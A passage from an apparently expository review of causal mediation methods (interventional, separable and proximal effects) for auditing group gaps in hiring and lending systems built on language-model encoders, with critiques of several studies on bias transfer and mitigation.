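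The two effects add up to −0.24, although the true total effect is −0.26. Random draws remove the connection between an applicant's CV and form. In the recruiter's files, strong matches are more common among applicants without a break, so giving applicants with A = 1 random embeddings from their own group would lower their rate from 30 to 24 per cent. Random embeddings from the other group would raise it from 30 to 36 per cent. The recruiter would see a gain of six places per 100, half the indirect effect of 12, so the auditor should report the actual rate beside the effect.

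Interventional effects do not solve the problem of human review if the auditor has only past files. The record that the reviewer reads is then part of L, and overlap fails because identical records always have identical embeddings. An experiment with randomised scores would restore overlap. In the example where a place requires approval from both the reviewer and the model, the experiment would give E[Y(1, G(0))] = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, but the natural counterpart could still be anything from 0 to 0.40.

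### Can there be an indirect effect on nobody?

Mediation usually means that A changes M and that this change then alters Y, both in the same person. In *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, Miles (2022) proves that an interventional indirect effect can be far from zero even when nobody has such an effect. Miles proposes two tests for a measure of mediation. It should be zero if no individual has an indirect effect, and it should not have the opposite sign to the individual effects if they all point the same way. The natural indirect effect passes both tests, but the interventional one fails both when there is an exposure-induced confounder and can fail them without one under Robins's model.

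Miles's construction divides people into two types. In one type, A changes the mediator, but the mediator has no influence on the outcome. In the other, the mediator influences the outcome, but A does not change the mediator. A shortlisting version might look like this:

| Half of applicants | Strong match if A = 0 | Strong match if A = 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a required licence | Yes | No | Always rejected |
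| With the licence | Yes | Yes | Shortlisted if the match is strong |

The licence holders get a place whichever group they belong to, and nobody else does, so nobody loses a place because of A. If the auditor draws embeddings at random, every embedding under A = 0 is a strong match, so all 50 licence holders per 100 applicants keep their places. Under A = 1 only half of the embeddings are strong matches, so half of the licence holders draw a weak one and 25 places remain. The interventional indirect effect is therefore −0.25. Miles shows that his construction can produce an effect arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25.

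If A never affected who held a licence, the auditor could include the licence in C and draw embeddings only from people with the same licence status, which would make the effect zero. Miles rules out this repair by letting the types differ only through a variable L that A affects. He also tries two versions of drawing the mediator within levels of L, and neither passes the tests.

Miles illustrates the consequence with an HIV programme in Nigeria. The cause is the choice between two drug regimens, the mediator is adherence (how reliably patients took their pills), and the outcome is treatment failure. Even if researchers knew that the interventional indirect effect was 0.14 percentage points, they could not conclude, without further assumptions, that adherence transmitted the regimen's effect in even one patient.

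VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated the objection in 2017. They argued that such a result would occur only in "extremely unusual settings", because the people whose mediator responds to the cause would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that ruling this out requires a further assumption. Even with that assumption, a non-zero effect shows only that some mediation occurs, and the effect's sign may be wrong. In hiring, the two groups seem unlikely to be completely separate, but partial separation is common. In the career-break example, a break weakens the CVs of the applicants whom the head rejects anyway.

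The problem disappears under the stronger assumption that the cause and the mediator do not interact on average among people with the same M(0) and C. The natural and interventional indirect effects are then equal, and the formula with L identifies both. A head with a cut-off will usually violate this assumption.

Another reply is to give up the claim about mediation. In 2014, VanderWeele and Robinson proposed a version that never changes anyone's group. It compares the outcomes of people with A = 1 when their mediators follow their own group's distribution with their outcomes when the mediators follow the other group's. It requires only that no unmeasured variable confounds the mediator and the outcome. Miles considers this version useful for finding where an intervention might reduce a disparity. It also suits an auditor who doubts that group membership is a cause, because only the embedding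 changes.

### Separable effects

Robins and colleagues avoid changing the mediator at all. They assume instead that the cause has components that someone could change one at a time. In their main example, the cause is smoking, the mediator is high blood pressure and the outcome is a heart attack. Let N be exposure to nicotine and O exposure to everything else in a cigarette. In existing data N and O always equal A, because smokers get both and people who have quit get neither. The separable effects are

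Direct: E[Y(n = 0, o = 1)] − E[Y(n = 0, o = 0)]

Indirect: E[Y(n = 1, o = 1)] − E[Y(n = 0, o = 1)]

E[Y(n = 0, o = 1)] is the heart-attack rate if everyone smoked nicotine-free cigarettes. If nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, the other components do not affect blood pressure, and nothing confounds blood pressure and heart attacks, then the mediation formula gives this rate from data on ordinary smokers. The number is the same as for the natural effects, but a future trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could show that it is wrong, which no trial of smoking and blood pressure alone could do.

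The effects are identifiable only if no variable responds to both components. If an exposure-induced confounder L responds to only one component, the effects are still identifiable, but the formula depends on which component L responds to.

Finding the components does not remove confounding. Robins and colleagues imagine a trial of ivermectin for river blindness. The drug can damage sight by provoking an immune reaction, and only trial participants have access to a clinic that treats the reaction. People who readily accept medical treatment are more likely both to buy ivermectin outside the trial and to accept the clinic's drugs inside it. This willingness is a cross-world confounder, like the genetic marker in the knee surgery example. An experiment that assigned only trial participation and ivermectin would not reveal the confounding, but one that also opened the clinic to people outside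 the trial could reveal it.

### Can a group signal be split?

Suppose A is a gender signal that appears in the CV as a first name and pronouns, and on the application form as "Ms" or "Mr". Let N be the signal in the CV, which only the encoder reads, and O the title on the form, which only the head reads. The two match in real applications, but the auditor can change each one separately and run all four combinations. The auditor can check in the software that the encoder does not receive the form and that the head receives the CV only as an embedding.

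The decision for n = 0 and o = 1 is the same as Y(1, M(0)) from running the system on an edited CV. The split also gives the direct effect a practical meaning, as the gap that would remain if the recruiter hid gender from the encoder but left it on the form.

If the head receives only the embedding, there is no component O and the whole effect passes through the encoder. If a recruiter also reads the CV, the name on it reaches both the recruiter and the encoder. An experimenter can still separate the two effects by giving the recruiter a CV with one name and the encoder the same CV with another.

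Group membership has no such convenient parts. A career break appears in both the CV and the form, so the split depends on which component causes breaks. Suppose breaks and CVs have no hidden common cause. Of applicants with A = 0 and no break, 70 per cent have a strong match, which gives the following results for the career-break example:

| Breaks respond to | E[Y(n = 0, o = 1)] | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
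|---|---|---|---|
| O only | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| N only | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Both | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified |

The share that passes through the embedding ranges from less than half of the loss to all of it. To choose a row, the auditor would have to name a part of group membership that causes career breaks and could change while the other parts stayed the same. Robins and colleagues warn that inventing two copies of A on paper does not provide such a part, because nobody could set the copies to different values. Lai and colleagues give an example with real parts, a cancer antibody whose three components each aim at a different target. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that sex and race do not consist of separable causes applies to this method directly.

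### Adding the missing mediators

An auditor who wants to keep natural effects could try to make cross-world independence more credible by adding the mediators that the analyst left out, as Lai and colleagues propose. They suggest treating "sufficient mediators" the way researchers usually treat confounders. Researchers cannot prove that they have measured every confounder, but they can measure the likely ones and test how much a hypothetical missing one would change the result.

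This turns an abstract condition into a list of things to measure, such as schooling and career breaks, but the conditions become stricter as the analyst separates more paths. With p mediators in sequence, the analyst can divide the total effect into p + 1 parts by assigning each mediator all of the effect that passes through it first. A complete division has 2^p paths, or eight for three mediators, and also requires a mediator's value under A = 0 to be unrelated to the same person's value under A = 1, which is implausible for something as stable as education.

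The knee surgery example also shows that missing mediators are only part of the explanation, because the genetic marker existed before surgery and so was not a mediator. Adding scars as a mediator would identify the effect through scars and walking speed together. It would not isolate the effect through walking speed, because the marker would still connect the scars a patient would have after surgery with the walking speed they would have without it. The analyst would have to measure the marker to isolate that effect.

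### Proxies for an unmeasured confounder

Interventional effects allow exposure-induced confounders, but those confounders must be measured. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (Zhang, Shan and Li, 2026) replaces this requirement with two proxies, Z₁ and Z₂, that are imperfect indicators of a hidden confounder U. Given the measured variables, Z₁ can be related to the outcome only through U, and Z₂ can be related to the mediator and to Z₁ only through U.

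The method looks for a "bridge function" b that satisfies

E[Y | Z₁, A = 1, M, C] = E[b(Z₂, M, C) | Z₁, A = 1, M, C].

Both sides contain only observed variables. If the proxies carry enough information about U, the averages of Y and b also agree at every value of the unobserved U. The analyst can then average b over Z₂ as it occurs under A = 1 and over M as it occurs under A = 0. For example, if Y is 2M + U plus noise and Z₂ is U plus noise, then b = 2M + Z₂. When U and the proxies are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as U.

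Zhang and colleagues applied the method to racial differences in life satisfaction among 4,090 older Americans (865 Black and 3,225 white). The mediator was how often people experienced everyday discrimination, and the hidden confounder was socio-economic status. They used a parent's years of education as Z₁ and the respondent's wealth as Z₂, and repeated the analysis with four pairs of proxies. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 7, their machine-learning estimates ranged from −0.025 to −0.046 for the indirect effect and from −0.287 to −0.314 for the direct effect.

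Only one of the four intervals for the indirect effect lay clearly below zero. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as modest but "non-negligible", which is a favorable reading of a result that depends on the choice of proxy. That choice is also disputable, because discrimination at work could reduce a person's wealth directly, and wealth would then be related to the mediator by a route other than U.

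A recruiter could in principle use the method when CVs and reviewers' decisions have a hidden common cause. It would be easier to apply with the model's score as the mediator than with the full embedding, because the estimator requires the mediator's distribution.

### The New York mortgage study

*Decomposing Discrimination*, a working paper from March 2026, applies interventional effects to 89,465 mortgage applications made in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0 per cent of Black applicants and 9.5 per cent of white applicants, a raw gap of 7.5 percentage points. The mediators are the ratio of debt to income, the ratio of the loan to the property's value, income and credit score. From a random subsample of 30,000 applications, the study obtains these estimates:

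| Effect of race on refusals | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect, through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| Total | 7.9 | Not given |

The study concludes that about 77 per cent of the gap passes through finances shaped by structural inequality. According to the study, this holds even if unmeasured variables affect both finances and refusals, because its assumptions cover only confounding between race and the other variables. If that were true, the study would avoid the hardest requirement in mediation analysis.

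The proof does not support the claim. Written with C for the covariates, its central step is

E[Y(a, m) | C] = E[Y(a, m) | A = a, C] = E[Y | A = a, M = m, C].

The first equality follows from the absence of cause–outcome confounding. The study attributes the second to consistency and overlap, but consistency gives only

E[Y | A = a, M = m, C] = E[Y(a, m) | A = a, M = m, C].

The right-hand side is an average over applicants whose observed finances are m. To extend it to all applicants with A = a, the proof needs Y(a, m) ⟂ M given A and C. The study claims this condition is unnecessary. Miles keeps a version that also conditions on the exposure-induced confounders, as do Zhang and colleagues.

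An invented example satisfies all of the study's stated assumptions and still gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of each group lives in neglected neighbourhoods. Lenders refuse 34 per cent of applicants from these neighbourhoods and 10 per cent of the others, and they ignore both race and debt. The share of applicants with high debt is as follows:

| Neighbourhood | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
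| Neglected | 60% | 80% |
| Other | 20% | 40% |
| All | 40% | 60% |

Among applicants with A = 1, two thirds of those with high debt live in neglected neighbourhoods, compared with a quarter of those with low debt. The refusal rate is therefore 26 per cent for applicants with high debt and 16 per cent for those with low debt. An analyst who applied the study's formula without data on neighbourhoods would find an indirect effect of (0.6 − 0.4) × (26 − 16) = 2 percentage points and an offsetting direct effect of −2, although both true effects are zero.

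The study also describes its direct effect as a "conservative lower bound" on the natural direct effect. The argument assumes that worse finances never help an applicant, and it uses Jensen's inequality, which requires a curved relationship that the study does not assume. Suppose there are two applicants. Under A = 0, the first would have high debt and the second low debt, and both would get a loan whatever their debt. Under A = 1, lenders would refuse only the second applicant, and only if that applicant's debt were high. More debt never helps either applicant. The natural direct effect is zero because the second applicant keeps low debt, but the interventional direct effect is 0.25 because random draws give that applicant high debt half the time.

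The data have two more problems. The study infers credit scores from the interest rate when a loan was approved and from the lender's stated reason when it was refused. The outcome therefore partly determines a mediator, which can make credit scores appear to explain refusals better than they do. The study also treats the racial make-up and income of an applicant's neighbourhood as unaffected by the applicant's race, although its limitations section acknowledges that race may have influenced where the applicant lives.

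The 77 per cent still has a meaning as a statistical comparison. If Black applicants had the same distribution of the four recorded measures as white applicants from similar neighbourhoods, and the observed relationship between these measures and refusals among Black applicants stayed the same, the model would predict a gap of 1.9 points instead of 7.9. Economists have long compared wages in a similar way. The 77 per cent is a causal effect only if no unmeasured variable affects both finances and refusals, and the study lists inherited wealth and wage discrimination as likely examples of such variables. The remaining 1.9 points are not a minimum estimate of discrimination by lenders, because they may reflect differences that the data do not record.

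### Choosing an effect

The controlled direct effect, which fixes the embedding at one value for everyone, can also be identified when there are measured exposure-induced confounders. In the career-break example, it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.20 if every applicant has a strong match and zero if nobody does. An auditor who has no reason to prefer one vector can average over observed ones. Weighting the two values by the share of applicants with and without strong matches under A = 0 (0.6 and 0.4) gives 0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.12, which is the interventional direct effect.

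The total effect minus a controlled direct effect gives the "portion eliminated" by setting all embeddings to the same value. Here it is −0.06 or −0.26, depending on the embedding chosen. Miles shows that this difference can be nonzero even when the cause never changes the mediator, so it does not measure mediation.

| The auditor's question | Suitable effect | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the loss passes through each applicant's own embedding? | Natural direct and indirect effects | Cross-world independence, or running the system on edited records |
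| What would change if one group's embeddings followed the other group's distribution? | Interventional indirect effect | Measured confounders of embedding and decision, or valid proxies |
| What gap would remain if the recruiter hid the signal from the encoder but not from the head? | Separable direct effect | Parts of the signal that someone can change separately |
| Do the groups fare differently when their embeddings are the same? | Controlled direct effect | No unmeasured confounding of group and decision, or of embedding and decision |

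The auditor can answer all four questions about a name on a CV by running the software. When the auditor studies group membership from past files, the second and fourth questions are usually the most realistic to answer. None of these effects can be used to predict what would happen if the recruiter replaced the encoder and retrained the head.

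## Experiments that change the representation

To learn what would happen if the recruiter replaced the encoder, someone has to replace it, train a new head and count the resulting decisions. Researchers have run several experiments roughly like this, mostly on language models. In some, they overwrite part of the model's internal state while it runs. In others, they change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), adapt the model to a task and measure the gap between groups.

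### Swapping activations inside GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, calculated natural effects inside GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word of a text. The cause is one word in a prompt, and the outcome is the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she". After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1, so the total effect, measured as a proportional change, is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

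The mediators are parts of the model, either neurons (the individual numbers in a word's internal vector) or attention heads (which control how much each word's vector draws on the other words). Attention heads are unrelated to the classifier head h. To measure the natural direct effect, Vig and colleagues changed the word "nurse" but kept the mediator at its value from the original prompt. To measure the pure indirect effect, they kept "nurse" and inserted the mediator's value from the edited prompt. They did not need to assume cross-world independence because they could run both prompts.

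Across 2,873 prompts about professions, Vig and colleagues found an average total effect of 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225 in the largest. The effect was only 0.12 in a small version with random weights, so the association comes from training. In the trained small version, swapping about 4 per cent of the neurons had as much effect as swapping all of them. But when neurons were swapped one at a time, their effects added up to only 4, compared with 112 when all were swapped at once. An auditor who tested an embedding one coordinate at a time could similarly miss nearly the whole effect.

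The effect of attention was similarly concentrated. On sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, 10 of the small model's 144 attention heads reproduced the effect of all 144. The direct and pure indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, so there was little mediated interaction.

These effect sizes should be interpreted cautiously. A proportional change has no upper limit, so prompts with a very low starting ratio can dominate an average. In the small model, the effect was 129 for professions stereotyped as female and 15 for those stereotyped as male. For the pronoun sentences, Vig and colleagues dropped examples with negative or small total effects before reporting their main results. The small model's total effect was 0.25 on the 87 sentences they kept and 0.12 on all 160. Results for BERT and similar models were mixed.

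These outcomes are the relative probabilities GPT-2 assigns to pronouns, not allocations of something like a job, and Vig and colleagues classify the harm as representational. To connect this work to allocation harm, a researcher would have to train a head to make decisions from the model's vectors, then repeat the swap with those decisions as the outcome.

### Simulated admissions and hiring

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, came closer to studying allocation by asking small language models to accept or reject hypothetical applicants. The cause is a name that suggests the applicant's race, and the outcome is the model's answer, "Yes" or "No". When both groups had the same distribution of qualifications, Google's Gemma 2B admitted 62 per cent of university applicants with white-sounding names and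 50 per cent of those with Black-sounding names.

The mediator is a "race subspace", a set of directions in the model's internal vector. Nguyen and Tan trained a search to find directions with a particular property: replacing one applicant's component along them with another applicant's should change the decision just as swapping the names would. If P projects a vector onto the subspace, the new vector is

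H′ = (I − P)·H(target) + P·H(source).

The best subspace had 500 of the vector's 2,048 dimensions. In admissions, the swap gave the same decision as changing the name in 85 per cent of test pairs.

This swap resembles a natural indirect effect, except that the source applicant may have different qualifications. If the subspace also encodes grades, the swap transfers some information about them too. An auditor could avoid this by taking the source vector from the same applicant's profile with a different name.

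Nguyen and Tan's repair gave every applicant the average component along the subspace. Any remaining inequality is then closer to a controlled direct effect than to a natural one, because the mediator has the same value for everyone. The repair reduced inequality, measured as the spread of decisions across four racial versions of each profile, by 58 per cent in admissions and 38 per cent in hiring. However, white applicants went from the highest admission rate of the four groups to the lowest, 57.5 per cent compared with 62.75 per cent for Black applicants.

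The repair also depended on the prompt format. When Nguyen and Tan presented the profiles as bulleted lists, the same intervention cut admissions from about 40 per cent to below 6 per cent for every group. A subspace that works for one prompt format is therefore weak evidence of a general representation of race. Gemma also makes the decision itself, without a separate head trained on past decisions.

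### The bias transfer hypothesis

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) changed a model before fine-tuning it for a task. They named and tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", that stereotypes learned in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning. Upstream bias means the group associations in the pre-trained model, and downstream bias means the gaps in the fine-tuned classifier's outputs.

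The cause in these experiments is the state of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, before fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues started some versions from random weights, added noise to the word vectors of others, and removed directions associated with bias from others. They then fine-tuned each version on one of two tasks. One was identifying a person's occupation from their online biography, using a dataset of over 400,000 biographies. The other was flagging toxic comments, using just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

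These changes altered upstream bias drastically but downstream bias much less. Across occupations, the gaps between "she" and "he" biographies with pre-training had a correlation of 0.93 with the gaps without it. In the toxicity task, the correlation across terms for social groups was 0.64. Removing bias directions still left the classifier 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography.

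Steed and colleagues then used regression to compare upstream bias with imbalances in the fine-tuning data:

| Task | Change in upstream bias | Change in fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Score falls by 0.3: women's relative recognition rate rises by 0.5% | 10% more "she" biographies in an occupation: the rate rises by 6.5% |
| Toxicity | Negative sentiment rises by 0.1: false flags rise by 3.7% | 10% more toxic mentions of a group: false flags rise by 6.3% |

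These associations do not show what would happen if a developer changed the data. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation, the pre-trained model's gaps hardly changed. The researchers suggest that pronoun counts are only a proxy for how people write about men and women.

Another of their experiments shows that pre-training can still matter. They removed every comment that mentioned the group terms from the toxicity training data. The pre-trained model kept nearly the same pattern of false flags, with a correlation of 0.93, but without pre-training the correlation fell to 0.09. The pre-trained model had apparently learned negative associations elsewhere. The encoder's contribution therefore depends on the data used to adapt it.

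Steed and colleagues estimate the total effects of the starting weights on the finished classifier. Fine-tuning changed the encoder as well as the head, so they did not test a frozen embedding. Removing pre-training also made the classifiers worse, with accuracy in the toxicity task falling from 94 to 67 per cent. The outcomes are labels for texts, but if a recruiter used the occupation classifier, its errors could keep candidates from getting interviews.

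Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT and reached similar conclusions. They also searched BERT's embedding space for words close to "he" and "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies before fine-tuning. The pre-trained model's gap then shrank in every occupation. This supports their emphasis on fine-tuning data, but not the title's claim that downstream mitigation is all you need. In their toxicity task, deleting group terms reduced bias only when the model had no pre-training.

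### Mitigation that survived fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) had earlier found, in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, that the effects of upstream bias mitigation could persist through later fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while penalising its reliance on group terms or dialect. They then replaced the head and fine-tuned the whole model on another dataset without further mitigation.

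For hate speech, they tested the finished classifiers on made-up sentences that mention different groups. The score below combines the gaps between each group term's false positive rate and the overall rate, so a lower score is fairer.

| Starting point | Tested after training on posts from Gab | Tested after training on posts from Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no earlier task | 20.0 | 11.5 |
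| Earlier task without mitigation | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Earlier task with mitigation | 12.2 | 6.9 |

Most of the improvement came from training on an earlier task, even without mitigation. Mitigation added 1.8 points in one case and 1.4 in the other, which is small compared with the variation between runs. The evidence for mitigation is somewhat stronger in a second test, on harmless newspaper sentences that mention groups, where mitigation in the earlier task raised accuracy from 67 to 75 per cent and from 77 to 81 per cent. But in a different pair of tasks, occupation prediction followed by working out whom a pronoun refers to, the mitigated model was more biased than one with no earlier task.

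Jin and colleagues also froze some of the mitigated encoders and trained only the new head. On the newspaper sentences, this raised accuracy from 75 to 84 per cent for the Gab classifier but lowered it from 81 to 65 per cent for the Stormfront classifier. In a third transfer, accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English fell from 81 to 65 per cent. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder gives the head less to work with, so the head relies on simple but misleading patterns.

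The comparison includes no frozen encoder without the mitigation, so the frozen results do not isolate the mitigation's effect. These encoders also relied on labels for hate speech or toxicity from the earlier tasks.

### Why a correlation is not an indirect effect

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied models whose weights never change. They asked versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral which of two occupations a pronoun referred to. They compared the models' own continuations of a sentence, the "intrinsic" measure, with their answers to multiple-choice prompts. They calculated how much more often a model chose each of 40 occupations when the pronoun was male. The intrinsic and prompted biases correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

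This figure is similar to Steed and colleagues' 0.93 but measures something different. Steed and colleagues correlated the downstream gaps of two systems that began from different weights, so a high value suggests that the starting weights mattered little. In Sivakumar and colleagues' study, the correlation is between two measures of the same model, and a high value means that prompting preserved the pattern of bias.

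Neither number is an indirect effect. A correlation does not measure the size of an effect. In the larger Llama model, average bias fell from 22 to 10 per cent with simple prompting, but the correlation stayed at 0.94. Similarly, if an encoder added five points to the gap in every occupation, its effect would be five points, but the correlation between the old and new gaps would still be 1.

A correlation can also come from a common cause. Steed and colleagues found correlations of 0.43 and 0.59 between upstream and downstream bias in their original models, and attributed most of this to cultural patterns in both sets of training data. Suppose the shortlisting system's head learned gender from the application form and copied biased past decisions. Its gender gaps could match the embedding's stereotypes perfectly across occupations even if it gave the embedding no weight, making the indirect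 effect zero.

The same objection applies to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a recruitment audit. The audit removes the explicit demographic label from a prompt and identifies that label as the main cause of score gaps. It then cites association tests on word embeddings as corroboration. Removing the label intervenes on the cause, but the association tests do not measure how much of the label's effect passes through the embeddings.

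Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and one of their experiments supports that caution. They began prompts with reversed stereotypes, such as a statement that all flutists are men. The correlation between intrinsic and downstream bias changed to −0.62 in the smaller Llama model and −0.80 in the larger one, but remained 0.87 in Falcon. The prompts left the weights unchanged, so the relation between the two biases depends on the adaptation as well as the model.

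The studies may disagree because they adapted their models differently. Fine-tuning on a large labelled dataset can overwrite an encoder's associations, whereas prompting leaves them in place unless the prompt counteracts them. Jin and colleagues' mitigation may have lasted better because they trained it into the whole model. During later fine-tuning, the mitigated model's reliance on group terms stayed low, and the gradients that could have increased it were small. But the studies also used different models, tasks and measures of bias, so comparing them does not prove this explanation.

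A frozen encoder with a trained head falls between fine-tuning and prompting, because the labels can change only the head.

### Frozen encoders with new heads

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested this arrangement directly. Their cause is a change to the encoder, and their outcome is the gender gap in a new classifier's predictions. They retrained three language models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as possible answers. The training objective lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer and raises the other. It also penalises

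(p_stereotyped − p_other)²,

which discourages the model from simply reversing the stereotype. A final term keeps the model's predictions on neutral prompts close to the original ones.

The retraining reduced the difference between the two answers' probabilities by 85 to 93 per cent. Arzaghi and colleagues then froze each model, converted records from three datasets into sentences, computed the sentences' embeddings and trained a logistic regression on them as the head. The table gives the gap in positive predictions between men and women, in percentage points, before and after changing the encoder.

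| Encoder | In employment | Income above $50,000 | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8.4 → 7.1 | 30.2 → 29.9 | 7.9 → 7.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 7.1 → 5.4 | 30.3 → 30.1 | 6.3 → 6.7 |
| Phi-3 | 7.5 → 6.3 | 30.3 → 30.2 | 3.8 → 2.4 |

Each difference is a total effect of the encoder. The effects mostly go in the expected direction, but they are far smaller than the change in the models' answers to stereotyped questions. The income gap hardly moved. One likely reason is that the records include each person's sex and related facts, such as occupation and working hours, which a head can still use.

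Across the study's three fairness measures, 24 of the 27 frozen comparisons improved, eight of nine on each measure. If the nine comparisons on a measure were independent coin tosses, the probability of at least eight improving would be (9 + 1) / 2⁹, or about 0.02. They are not independent, because the three encoders share the same datasets. Arzaghi and colleagues repeated the experiment on three splits of the data but do not report repeating the encoders' retraining.

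They also fine-tuned the same models, which tests more directly whether adaptation explains the earlier disagreement. The employment gap fell by 1.2 to 1.7 points with frozen encoders and by only 0.2 to 0.8 with fine-tuning, as the explanation predicts. But the income gap fell more with fine-tuning (0.5 to 1.1 points) than with frozen encoders (0.1 to 0.3 points), so fine-tuning does not always erase the effect of an upstream repair.

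The most informative comparison changes the encoder and the head's training data together. In some runs, Arzaghi and colleagues added a copy of every training record with the person's gender reversed. With a frozen Llama encoder, the employment gaps were as follows:

| | Original training data | Reversed copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Retrained encoder | 7.1 | 1.4 |

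Replacing the encoder removes 1.3 points with the original data but 6.6 points with the reversed copies. The other two encoders show the same pattern, but the income data does not. A single number for "the encoder's contribution" would therefore be misleading without a description of the data used to train the head.

These datasets record whether people had jobs, earned more than $50,000 or were good credit risks. The classifiers' predictions did not determine whether anyone got a job or loan. A larger simulation uses hiring decisions as its outcome but does not freeze the encoder. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, presented candidates for 177 occupations to 29 language models. Models with alignment training, which adapts a model to human norms and preferences, selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical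 men. They selected Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others.

In ten pairs of models with and without alignment training, the training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disability. These are total effects, because alignment training changes a model's entire behaviour. Before alignment training, the models hardly responded to qualifications either, so part of the change may come from models learning to be selective at all. Wang and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations layer by layer. In the later layers, alignment training shifted gender and race towards higher odds of hiring and disability towards lower odds. This comparison shows where the models differ but does not estimate an indirect effect through any layer.

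### Crossing encoders with label sets

A recruiter could measure the encoder's contribution by combining every encoder with every set of labels and training a new head for each combination. With two encoders and two label sets, the experiment would have these steps:

1. Train several copies of each encoder from different random starting points, without task labels, and freeze them.
2. Choose two label sets for the same CVs, such as past shortlisting decisions and assessments by trained reviewers who cannot see names or other signs of group.
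3. For every encoder copy and label set, train several heads in the same way, with the same other inputs.
4. Run every system on the same new applicants, and set each cut-off so that all systems shortlist the same total number of people.
5. Measure the gap between the groups in places per 100 applicants.

Let D(k, l) be the average gap with encoder k and label set l. The encoder's effect with label set l is D(1, l) − D(0, l). In an invented example, the averages might be:

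| | Blind assessments | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference encoder | 1 | 5 |
| New encoder | 2 | 8 |

The new encoder widens the gap by one place when the labels are blind assessments and by three when they are past decisions. The interaction is 8 − 5 − 2 + 1 = 2 places, which arise only when the new encoder is combined with past decisions. The encoder's share of the rise from one place to eight is one place if the encoder changes first and three if the labels change first. The recruiter should therefore publish all four averages.

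Extra heads cannot replace extra encoders. Suppose the gap varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 places between copies of an encoder and one place between heads trained on the same copy. With one copy of each encoder and 50 heads per copy, the standard error of the difference between the encoders is

√[2 × (1.5² + 1²/50)] ≈ 2.1.

Five copies with ten heads each also require 50 heads per encoder, but the standard error falls to

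√[2 × (1.5²/5 + 1²/50)] ≈ 1.0.

An effect of three places would be hard to distinguish from chance in the first experiment but fairly clear in the second. A recruiter who only wants to choose between two finished encoders can skip the extra copies.

A trial version could use the synthetic CVs in FairCVdb, which come with both biased and unbiased scores. Training heads on each set of scores would show whether the differences that Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found between encoders persist when the labels are unbiased.

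The auditor can also estimate natural effects within the crossed design. For each finished system, the auditor can change the names on the CVs and split the effect into the part that passes through the embedding and the part that passes through the form. Comparing the indirect effects across systems would show whether the new encoder makes the head more sensitive to names. If the overall gap grew but the name effect did not, the auditor would next look at other parts of the CV, such as schools or job histories.

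To observe real allocations, an employer could randomly assign vacancies to different systems and record who received interviews and jobs. The employer should randomise whole vacancies instead of individual applicants, because applicants for the same job compete with each other. Recruiters would also need to follow the same review procedure for every system. Otherwise, a difference in hiring could come from how they responded to the software rather than from the encoder.
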